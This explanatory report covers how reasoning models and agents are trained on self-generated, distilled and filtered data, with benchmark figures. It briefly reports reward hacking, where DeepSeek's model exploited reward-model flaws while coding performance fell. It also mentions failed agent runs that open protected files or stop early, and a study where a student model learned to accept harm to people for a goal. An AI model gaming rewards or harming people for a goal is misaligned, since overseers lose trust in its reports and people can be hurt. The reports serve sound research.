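When problems have known answers, a model can be trained on its own correct solutions. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. It kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model.

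On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR raised the score to 68.8%. But a question the model always gets wrong never enters the training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each failed question as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. With hints the score was 72.5%, about the same as a GPT-3 model thirty times larger that was trained only on the answers. Hints made little difference on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where the score rose from 3.1% to 10.1% without them and 10.7% with them.

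Sampling more attempts is an alternative to giving hints. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled 32 attempts from Google's PaLM 2 models for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. Test accuracy rose by about 6 points for both the small and the large model.

The two teams disagree about which method produces more bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues found that hints produced many solutions with the right answer and the wrong reasoning, while Zelikman and colleagues found the same problem with more varied sampling. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. On a question with five choices, eight random guesses have a 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, chance of including the right answer, so extra attempts add many solutions that are correct by luck. Guessing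 the answer to a MATH problem is much harder.

Repeating the loop brings limited gains. In mathematics, the large PaLM 2 model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many attempts per problem. In programming, where there were only 2,342 training problems, the second round lowered the score, probably because of overfitting. The loop can also do less visible damage to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, reports that training only for accuracy often has this effect.

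### Why the loop stalls on hard problems

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.3% | 10% |

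With 32 attempts per problem, a developer gets training data for nearly every problem in the first row and about one in 30 in the third. When successes are rare, cutting the success rate to a tenth means the model needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of at least one success. The data therefore comes mostly from problems the model can already solve fairly often.

The loop can still make progress if practice on easier problems raises the success rate on harder ones. A rise from 0.1% to 1% would increase the share of problems with at least one success in 32 attempts from 3% to 28%. Progress stops when a round no longer enables the model to solve new problems, and the loop can't help where the success rate is zero. Zelikman and colleagues couldn't get the loop started with GPT-2, even on addition.

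A stronger teacher can provide solutions to problems that the student can't solve. The large PaLM 2 model solved about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems at least once. The small model improved more when trained on the large model's solutions than when trained on its own, and Singh and colleagues think this is because the large model had solved more of the problems.

### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

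DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the first well-known strong reasoning model that learned to reason without demonstrations. DeepSeek started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and used only reinforcement learning, with rewards based on rules that checked whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was inside the required tags. DeepSeek avoided reward models for this training because the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes.

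For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the algorithm compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. At a success rate of 1%, 85% of groups would contain no correct attempt, so this method also makes little progress on very hard problems.

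*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how.

DeepSeek needed a verifier and a great deal of computing instead of a teacher. The model wrote about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, at 512 attempts per step. Training took 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. Making the fine-tuning data for R1 took another 5,000 GPU hours.

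### Cost compared with distillation

Distillation looks even better when compute is considered. In DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, training on R1's traces beat reinforcement learning alone by a wide margin. The reinforcement learning run generated more than 5 million attempts of up to 32,768 tokens each and trained on them, while the distilled student only had to train on 800,000 finished examples, two or three times over. With equal compute, the gap would presumably have been wider.

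This leaves out the cost of the teacher. Turning DeepSeek-V3's base model into R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, or about $294,000, on top of pretraining. A developer who can download R1 pays none of this, so distillation is cheaper whenever a good enough teacher already exists. A developer who wants to surpass the best available teacher needs another source of improvement, most obviously reinforcement learning.

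### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes its rare successes more common. They often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a base model catches up with its trained version when both get hundreds of attempts, this suggests the base model could already solve the same problems.

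*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares several 7-billion-parameter models built on Qwen2.5-Math. The model distilled from R1 solved clearly more problems than the base model at every number of attempts, up to 256. The paper concludes that distillation gives a model new ways of reasoning, while the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

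Another explanation is that a teacher mainly adds knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tests this by comparing DeepSeek's own distilled model with a student trained only on a teacher's responses to questions the base model could already answer. It concludes that distilled models can solve a wider range of problems because they gain new knowledge rather than new reasoning patterns.

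However, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled training did extend what a model could solve, and argues that choosing problems near the limit of the model's ability can do so too. Large values of *k* can also overstate the base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Reinforcement learning looks better on measures that check the reasoning as well as the answer.

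The dispute matters less to a developer than it may seem, because making an existing ability reliable is valuable. A user who asks a question once gets little benefit from an ability that shows up in one attempt out of 200. The dispute matters most on problems that the base model never solves, where a teacher is the safer choice.

### Learning from extra context

A model can also act as its own teacher if it has information that the student version won't have. STaR's hints were an early example. In newer work, called self-distillation, a copy of the model receives extra context, and the student learns to match that copy's output without the extra context.

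*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026) trains a model on its own outputs to reduce the compute it needs for reasoning. A frozen copy of the model writes a full reasoning trace and an answer. The model being trained sees only the first part of the trace, cut off at a random point, and learns to give each token of the answer the same probability as the frozen copy does. The method needs no reference answers.

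The table shows Qwen3-4B's percentage of correct answers before and after this training. Each column is a separate training run, tested on the same kind of problem. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | GSM8K | MATH 500 | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.3 → 63.5 | 21.2 → 25.8 | 26.0 → 35.1 |
| 512 | 83.2 → 92.1 | 45.4 → 58.0 | 60.3 → 63.2 |
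| 2,048 | 93.6 → 93.8 | 80.8 → 85.6 | 76.6 → 78.3 |
| 8,192 | 94.5 → 93.6 | 91.4 → 91.2 | 84.9 → 81.3 |

The gains are large when the model has a low token limit for reasoning and disappear when the limit is high. On Dolci Math, a harder set, the score with a limit of 8,192 tokens fell from 34.2 to 24.2. The main exception was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, also with about 4 billion parameters, whose MATH 500 score rose from 56.2 to 69.4 even at the highest limit. It may have been running out of tokens before this training, because its score was still rising with the limit. Models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters followed the same general pattern.

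Self-distillation therefore works even in very small models, but here it mostly reduced the compute needed to use abilities they already had. It can't replace a stronger teacher for a developer who wants the student to solve harder problems.

### When an outside teacher is unnecessary

A large base model can learn to reason without a teacher if it already solves some of the problems and a program can check the answers. The best evidence is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. DeepSeek later added demonstrations and general training to produce R1, which scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME 2024 and 4.3 points lower on GPQA's science questions. R1-Zero still had some outside help, because some of the web pages in its base model's pretraining data contained answers by OpenAI's models.

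The demonstrations helped more with usability. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and scored 46.6 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. A version that DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples, few enough for people to write or edit, scored 71.7. Its AIME score was only 59.0 until further reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0. The finished R1 scored 83.3 on IFEval.

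Smaller or weaker models have more to gain from a teacher. Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-V3's base model from 15.6 to 77.9 on AIME 2024. It raised Qwen2.5-32B to 47.0, from a starting score that Liu and colleagues measured at 4.5. The models differ in more than size, but a model that starts with fewer successes has less to learn from. A teacher is also the better choice when the student lacks knowledge, because a verifier can reject a wrong fact but can't supply the right one.

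Open-ended writing is difficult because it has no reliable verifier, so the developer has to use a reward model. DeepSeek found that long training against a reward model led its model to exploit the reward model's flaws. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

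For problems with checkable answers, a developer can find out cheaply which case applies by drawing 64 attempts at each of a few hundred typical problems and counting how many problems the model solves at least once. The developer should also read some of the solutions to check for lucky guesses. If the model solves most of the problems, rejection sampling or reinforcement learning is worth trying before paying for a teacher. If it solves very few, traces from an open-weight model will probably help more than further attempts.

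## Demonstrations of agent work

Developers now want models to do many things that a single answer, however long, can't demonstrate. An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. In two direct comparisons, agents trained on the work of open-weight teachers did better than agents trained on the work of a closed model. Teachers can only demonstrate tasks they can finish, so long tasks are still a problem.

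### What a demonstration records

An agent demonstration records one attempt at a task, which researchers call a run or trajectory. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines it as:

run = (system message, task, (action 1, result 1), (action 2, result 2), …)

The model usually writes some reasoning before each action. To fix a program that rejects 29 February, for example, the agent might guess that the date check is at fault, search the code for it, read the file, change a line, run the tests, see one fail and correct the change. It needs an environment to work in, here a copy of the program that it can safely run and edit. It also needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and returns the results.

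A developer builds tasks whose results can be checked, has a teacher model attempt them, and trains a student model on the successful runs. The student learns to predict the teacher's reasoning and actions but not the tool results, which the environment will supply.

Some developers also leave bad actions out of the training target, as *DeNovoSWE* (2026) does with failed tool calls. The failed call and its result stay in the student's context, so the student can learn the correction without learning the mistake. Discarding every run that contains an error would remove these examples of correction, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) warns against keeping only error-free successes for the same reason.

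### A web agent trained on Gemini's runs

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) used the closed model Gemini 3 Pro for nearly the whole process. Gemini explored six websites as 250 invented users and wrote 3,000 tasks, each with a hint about what success would look like, such as a confirmation message on a settings page. It then attempted the tasks without the hints and used the hints to judge the attempts. This left 2,322 successful runs, averaging seven steps.

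The student was Qwen3.5-9B. On 381 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses the same websites, its score rose from 31.0% to 41.5%, closing about half the gap to Gemini's 51.2%. When it was also trained on the failed runs, it scored only 37.0%. On WorkArena, which uses office software that wasn't in the training data, its score rose from 33.3% to 51.5% on simple tasks. On longer tasks it rose from 2.2% to 9.7%, while Gemini scored 41.6%.

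Lù and Reddy also changed the reasoning in the training runs. Each block of reasoning originally had about 1,000 characters.

| Reasoning in the training runs | Student's WebArena score (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5 |
| Removed | 33.6 |
| Each block cut to 500 characters | 31.0 |
| Each block cut to 250 characters | 26.8 |
| New runs by Gemini with a larger thinking budget | 24.4 |
| No training | 31.0 |

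With 381 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so removing the reasoning may be no better than cutting it to 500 characters. But complete reasoning was clearly better than either. Lù and Reddy suspect that the truncated reasoning taught the student to stop partway through its own reasoning.

The result with the larger thinking budget matters most for closed teachers. Gemini still solved 64% to 79% of the training tasks, depending on the site, compared with 69% to 85% on the smaller budget, yet the student performed worse than before training. The visible reasoning wasn't any longer. Lù and Reddy hypothesize that Gemini did more of its reasoning out of view and wrote down only a summary. If so, a provider can make its model a much worse teacher by hiding part of the reasoning, even if customers still see every action. However, a summary is a complete text, so the results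 from cut blocks are only indirect evidence of how useful summaries are for training. A developer whose teacher shows partial reasoning should also try training on the actions alone.

Reasoning mattered even more in programming. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 4,200 runs by the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air. The student solved 41.0% of the test problems when the runs included the teacher's reasoning and 23.0% when they didn't. It had solved 24.4% before this training, so training on the actions alone produced no measurable gain. Open-weight teachers have an advantage here because the developer gets their full output, including the reasoning.

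### Closed and open software-agent datasets

Most software agents are evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real problems from Python projects. For each problem, the agent has to change the code so that a set of tests passes.

*SWE-smith* (2025) is a widely used dataset whose teacher is a closed model. A program introduces bugs into working code, and Claude fixes them. The released set contains 5,016 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Kimi-Dev* (2025). In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used a compressed version of the open-weight GLM-4.7 as the teacher instead. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the cloud company Nebius first trained the student on its own successful runs.

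| Dataset | Teacher | Runs | Student | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 5,016 | Qwen2.5-32B | 40.2 |
| Nebius's first stage | The student | 6,548 | Qwen2.5-72B | about 20 |
| SERA | GLM-4.6 (open-weight) | 25,224 | Qwen3-32B | 49.5 |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | GLM-4.7 (open-weight) | 100,000 | Qwen3-32B | 54.0 |

The SWE-smith score comes from *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026). The paper's own student model, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, rose from 22.0% to 64.0%. The paper also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%.

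These scores are weak evidence of how good the teachers are, because scores for SWE-smith's data vary by 15 points with no change of teacher. Shen and colleagues list only 32.6% for Qwen2.5-32B trained on that data, and they measured 25.3% for the newer Qwen3-32B. They allowed the agent 32,000 tokens of context per task, and doubling this limit raised their own best student's score from 49.5% to 54.2%.

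Developers continue to use both closed and open-weight models as teachers. *SWE-Next* (2026) selects 3,700 runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, while *Marathoner* (2026) uses 40,820 runs by the open-weight Kimi K3. *Marathoner* collected its runs in three harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so a developer can use a closed provider's harness without its model.

Shen and colleagues put the cost of a SWE-smith run at $0.52, including training on it, compared with $0.17 for a run by GLM-4.6 and $0.09 for one by GLM-4.5-Air. A typical run takes 35 calls to the model, which writes about 7,700 tokens in total but rereads some 749,000 tokens of earlier steps. At Claude's prices, the rereading cost $0.22 per run and the writing $0.12. For agent data, a provider's discount on text the model has already read can therefore affect the cost more than its price for new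 text.

### Changing only the teacher

Shen and colleagues made a nearly matched comparison between a closed and an open-weight teacher. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,776 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, separately, on 4,933 runs by GLM-4.5-Air, with both sets produced by the same method. The model scored 30.0% after training on Claude's runs and 38.5% after training on GLM's, so its gain over the original model was about two and a half times as large with GLM's data. The two teachers perform about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to GLM's longer and more detailed reasoning.

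Claude 3.7 is an old model. A student trained on 5,319 runs from the newer Claude 4 Sonnet scored higher, at 48.5%, but it had twice the context. The longer context added 5.1 points for a student trained on GLM-4.5-Air's runs. If it added as much here, Claude 4's student would have scored about 43% with the original context length, ahead of the 38.5% for GLM's student. This estimate is too rough to be conclusive, but it is a reason not to generalise from Claude 3.7's weaker result.

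GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.5-Air, both open-weight teachers, score 60.8% and 50.5% on the benchmark. After training on 16,000 of its teacher's runs, GLM-4.6's student scored 47.1% and GLM-4.5-Air's scored 46.6%. Shen and colleagues found that the stronger teacher's advantage appeared only with more data.

Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers by training Qwen3-8B on 10,000 runs from each. They tested the trained models on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified and on two tests of command-line work, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the easier TBLite.

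| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (%) | TBLite (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, compressed | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| GLM-4.6, compressed | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (closed) | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| No training | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Although GPT-5.3-Codex did best of the five models on these tests, it was the worst teacher on all three. Its hidden reasoning is an obvious possible cause, but the comparison can't separate that from other differences between the models. The researchers also chose their tasks in trials with GLM-4.7 as the teacher, which probably favoured GLM-4.7 but doesn't easily explain why Kimi was also a better teacher than Codex.

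The format of a teacher's runs can also make them bad training data. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), training on successful runs by Qwen3-235B and Claude improved a student's programming, while training on runs by OpenAI's o3-mini on the same tasks made it worse. o3-mini often wrote its reasoning in one message and called a tool in the next. The student learned to write messages that contained only reasoning and stopped calling tools altogether. Putting each piece of reasoning in the same message as the action that followed it fixed the problem. A developer should therefore read some of the student's failed runs before rejecting a teacher, since the fault may be in the format.

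Even among one company's models, the one with the highest benchmark score may not be the best teacher. Lù and Reddy trained an 8-billion-parameter student separately on runs by each of three Gemini models. The student scored 36.2% on WebArena with Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher and 27.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the newer model scores slightly higher on WebArena itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro had succeeded on fewer of the training tasks, so a teacher's success rate on those tasks was a better guide to the student's performance than the teacher's benchmark score. The student also had fewer Gemini 3.1 Pro runs to train on, which may explain part of the gap.

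### The flaws in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and said that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

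This matters least for comparisons that change only the teacher, because both students face the same faulty tests and start from the same base model, so any earlier exposure to the benchmark is the same for both. GLM-4.5-Air's lead over Claude 3.7 is about 42 problems, and there is no obvious reason for the faulty tests to favour GLM's student.

Comparisons between datasets are less reliable, because their students often start from different base models, which may have memorized different numbers of solutions. The faulty tests also lower the highest scores, which can hide differences between the best students. A second benchmark is a useful safeguard. The OpenThoughts-Agent student beat a student trained on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal data by 12.1 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 1.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A developer who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate the advantage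 for command-line work.

### What people, programs and the student can supply

People can demonstrate agent work, as they did for the Mind2Web and WebLINX datasets by carrying out tasks on websites step by step. But a recording of clicks and typing rarely includes the reasons for them. Such recordings may therefore help only about as much as the runs without reasoning, which produced a gain of 2.6 points instead of 10.5 on WebArena and none in Shen's programming experiment. People are also slow. At the $60 an hour assumed for written demonstrations, a run that took half an hour of programming would cost $30.

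Programs can build tasks and check the results, but they can't demonstrate the work. For example, a program that introduces a bug can fix it by undoing its own change. That gives the student model the right answer without showing it how to find the bug.

Both are good sources of tasks, however. Raoof and colleagues tried 95 ways of obtaining tasks, using GLM-4.7 to produce the runs. SWE-smith's bugs led to the best score on SWE-bench Verified (32.3%), and questions from the SuperUser forum led to the best on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (10.9%). The worst source gave 0.0% and 0.4%. The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice among the five teachers.

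As in mathematics, the student's own attempts help less when it starts out weak. Nebius's researchers had Qwen2.5-72B attempt each of their training tasks ten times and trained it on the successes. Its score rose from about 11% to about 20%, mostly because it made fewer of the formatting errors that had been common in its commands. In Raoof's experiments, reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen3-8B's average on the three tests only from 2.7% to 3.6%. After the model was first trained on GLM-4.7's runs, reinforcement learning raised its average from 15.1% to 21.7%.

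### Hard tasks drop out first

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one teacher gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, and that any wrong step ruins the run. They would finish 93% and 81% of seven-step tasks, but 61% and 22% of fifty-step tasks. Real agents can recover from many mistakes, so the difference may be smaller, but the weaker teacher's successful runs will still come mostly from short and easy tasks.

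Even strong teachers fail often. *Marathoner* ran Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses, and about a quarter of the attempts succeeded, assuming one attempt per task in each harness.

Training on easier tasks appears to produce a weaker student model. When Raoof and colleagues chose the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses, a rough sign of difficulty, the student's average score was 17.4%, compared with 14.1% for randomly chosen tasks. Keeping only runs with at least five turns also helped, even when the total amount of text was held equal.

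This complicates comparisons between teacher models. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compares runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models only on tasks that all four solved. This leaves out the hard tasks that only the strongest teacher can finish, as does Hu's comparison of teacher models for mathematics.

A developer can get successful runs on some hard tasks without a stronger model. *DeNovoSWE* gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro three attempts at each task and three more at those it hasn't solved perfectly. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) gives the teacher model privileged information based on a known fix, so that it can produce runs for problems it would have failed on its own. Adding these runs raised a student model's score by 8.0 points. The teachers were the open-weight models Qwen3-Coder-480B and GLM-5, so known fixes can replace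 some of the need for a frontier model, and public code repositories contain many of them.

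## Checking substitute data and the faults it can carry

Every source of training data produces errors, and a developer can catch many of them with five checks. Only one of these may need a strong model, and open-weight models have mostly been good enough for it in recent comparisons. Other faults pass the usual checks. Student models trained only on a teacher model's correct answers to science questions have picked up the teacher's attitude to harming people. Models trained only on other models' output for many generations can also lose most of the variety in the original data.

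### Five checks, cheapest first

1. Remove duplicates and anything that resembles a test question.
2. Verify answers with a program where possible.
3. Have a judge model score the rest.
4. Read a random sample.
5. Train a small trial student.

Simple text comparison is enough for the first check. Guha and colleagues removed every example that closely resembled a question in their tests. Removing duplicates mattered less. On science questions, they tried removing exact duplicates, near-duplicates or nothing, each with one, four or sixteen answers per question. The nine average scores ranged only from 34.2 to 36.2, with no clear pattern. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found that training on 500 mathematics problems with 128 attempts each worked about as well as training on 16,000 problems with four attempts each. Zeng's puzzle experiments showed a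 clear benefit from more kinds of problem, but 500 problems drawn at random from a large collection already cover many kinds.

The second check settles most cases in mathematics and programming and leaves the open-ended ones for the judge.

For the fourth check, reading 100 random examples is a reasonable start. If a fault affects 3% of the data, a sample of that size has a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of containing it at least once. For a fault in 1% of the data, the chance is 63%. Reading also turns up problems that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as the thousands of Qwen3 outputs that began with "Problem:".

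People checking the data should look for errors and odd formats, but should not reject a reasoning trace because it is tiresome to read. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate four kinds of trace. R1's traces scored lowest for clarity and consistency, at 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5, while short traces built by fixed rules scored 4.6 to 4.9. Yet all but one of the student models learned most from R1's traces and least from the rule-built ones.

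The trial student should be compared with a control trained on the same amount of data. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers and, for each filter, trained a model on 31,600 of the answers that passed. They compared it with a model trained on 31,600 answers chosen at random, so a filter couldn't look bad merely because it left less data. The gains from successive steps in their pipeline also appeared with much smaller datasets, so a first trial may not need that many examples.

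### Whether an open-weight judge is enough

Judging is the only check that may need a strong model. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains agents to delegate work to other agents while giving each one only the tools and files it needs. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 produced the training runs and judged them. The closed model GPT-6 Sol agreed with its verdicts on 91 of 100 randomly sampled runs.

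Two judges that both accept most of the data will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GLM-5.2 accepted 65% of the runs. If GPT-6 Sol accepted about the same share, the two would agree by chance about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). Correcting their actual agreement for chance then gives a kappa of roughly 0.8. That is good agreement, but it doesn't show that either judge was right. In *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), human experts checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 reasoning examples, and the kappa was 0.84. A developer can run the same test on any candidate judge with a day or so of human work.

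*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) compares LLM judges with human labels on translations of plain English into formal logic. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, matched the human labels more closely than the newer, closed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 did. The closed models rejected many faithful translations, including their own. GPT-5.4 scored its own output at 0.634, while Llama scored the same output at 0.856. The task is narrow, but the result suggests that the strongest model is not necessarily the best judge.

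Very small judges can be too inaccurate until the developer trains them. In *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 sorted 80.6% of documents correctly, compared with 92.3% for Claude Opus 5. After fine-tuning on the operator's own documents, it reached 91.1%, at about 1/280 of Claude's cost per document.

Choosing the better half of a dataset is easier than judging every example. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains simple classifiers on a small model's internal activations. Data selected by these classifiers trained a Llama 2 student about as well as data selected by DeepSeek-V3. *Follow the Features* (2026) replaces a 12-billion-parameter filter with one of 270 million parameters. The student trained on the smaller filter's selection had a combined score 6.7% lower than with the large filter but 40.1% higher than with random selection.

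Judges still miss many bad examples. In *DKL* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B rated questions and answers about books, and the researchers kept only the pairs with full marks. This removed only about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed. Judges also tend to rate long answers higher, which is another reason to read a sample of what they accept.

### How much filtering recovers

Filtering has helped a great deal with agent runs but little with mathematics traces. None of the mathematics filters that Guha and colleagues tried beat random selection, which gave an average score of 41.6. Keeping the shortest answers and removing non-English answers each gave 41.1, and removing answers with long paragraphs gave 38.0. Training on all 63,200 answers gave 41.9. In programming and science, the best filters did about as well as training on all the answers.

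For agents, *CLI-Universe* (2026) reports that training on 6,000 successful runs of command-line work produced a better student than training on the full set of 10,000. *From Procedures to Permissions* reports a larger effect on a score that combines task success with how precisely the agent grants permissions. The table shows the student's score in each case.

| Training data | Student | Checked | Unchecked |
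|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics traces, Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Command-line runs, *CLI-Universe* | Qwen3-32B | 33.4 | 28.2 |
| Web runs, Lù and Reddy | Qwen3.5-9B | 41.5 | 37.0 |
| Delegated work, *From Procedures to Permissions* | Qwen3.5-35B | 44.6 | 32.8 |

The last student scored 30.8 before training, so leaving out the check lost 86% of the gain. The judge rejected 1,542 of 4,413 runs, most often because the finished work was wrong or incomplete. The student trained without the check granted permissions less precisely than before training.

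The two kinds of data plausibly differ because a failed agent run often contains behaviour the developer wants to avoid, such as opening a protected file or stopping before the job is done, and the student imitates it. A wrong mathematics trace can still contain many useful steps. Filtering mathematics by answer also removes more of the hard problems, which were the most useful in ScaleDiff's results.

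### Whether a trace has to be right

Bhambri and colleagues tested whether trace correctness matters by giving students incorrect traces with correct answers. One type of question lists the dates of a man's jobs and asks where else he worked while he was at a certain university. A correct trace names the time relation ("during") and quotes the relevant fact. An incorrect trace names a different relation and quotes an irrelevant job, but is still followed by the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct.

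| Test | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (dates) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp (dates) | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp (dates) | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO (web searches) | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI (simple stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
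| bAbI (simple stories) | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Incorrect traces gave better results in three of the seven comparisons. One student model, asked about the university job, cited a month spent at an air force college years earlier but still gave the right answer. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that students learn the structure of the traces rather than their meaning.

The experiment is a weak test of reasoning, though. In five of the seven rows, the student did better with no trace than with a correct one, so the traces were mostly useless and their correctness could hardly matter much. The final answers were also always correct, whereas a teacher's ordinary mistakes can produce wrong answers.

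Yu and colleagues tested a setup closer to real practice. They had Qwen3-4B make 16 attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which produced 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions. They then trained several base models on one set or the other. Training only on incorrect solutions produced 94.7% of the gain from training on correct ones. On tests of science, programming and general knowledge, the two groups of models differed by about a point on average.

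Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 21.5 points on problems for which it had seen only wrong solutions, so the students hadn't simply memorised the mistakes. Training on correct solutions instead raised the gain to 23.3 points. When only 512 correct solutions were available, adding five times as many incorrect ones raised a smaller student's average from 20.4% to 26.4%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through, and that a student can learn this from a failed attempt. Du's results with wrong QwQ traces suggest the same. But the comparison probably favours the incorrect set somewhat. Problems the teacher always solves appear only in the correct set, so the incorrect set contains more hard problems.

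Test scores can also miss faulty reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examines the reasoning steps of a distilled medical model. On 784 questions that both this model and its original version answered correctly, 37.5% of the distilled model's assessable steps contained an error, compared with 22.1% for the original. A doctor who reads the explanation would be worse off with the distilled model, and filtering by final answer wouldn't remove the problem. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning that a model wrote to justify a known answer harmed the student even when the answer was correct.

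A developer can therefore tolerate wrong traces when the goal is better answers to hard problems and those answers will be checked by other means. Wrong traces are a poor choice for training agents, or any model whose users will rely on its reasoning.

### Attitudes that pass through correct answers

Even correct answers can change how a student behaves in unrelated situations. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios that each end at a decision. One version learned to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal, and the other to avoid it.

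The researchers measured the result with ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between its goal and people's safety. The original model avoided harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3% and the harm-accepting version in 24.9%. The two versions' knowledge scores and willingness to help with harmful requests did not change significantly.

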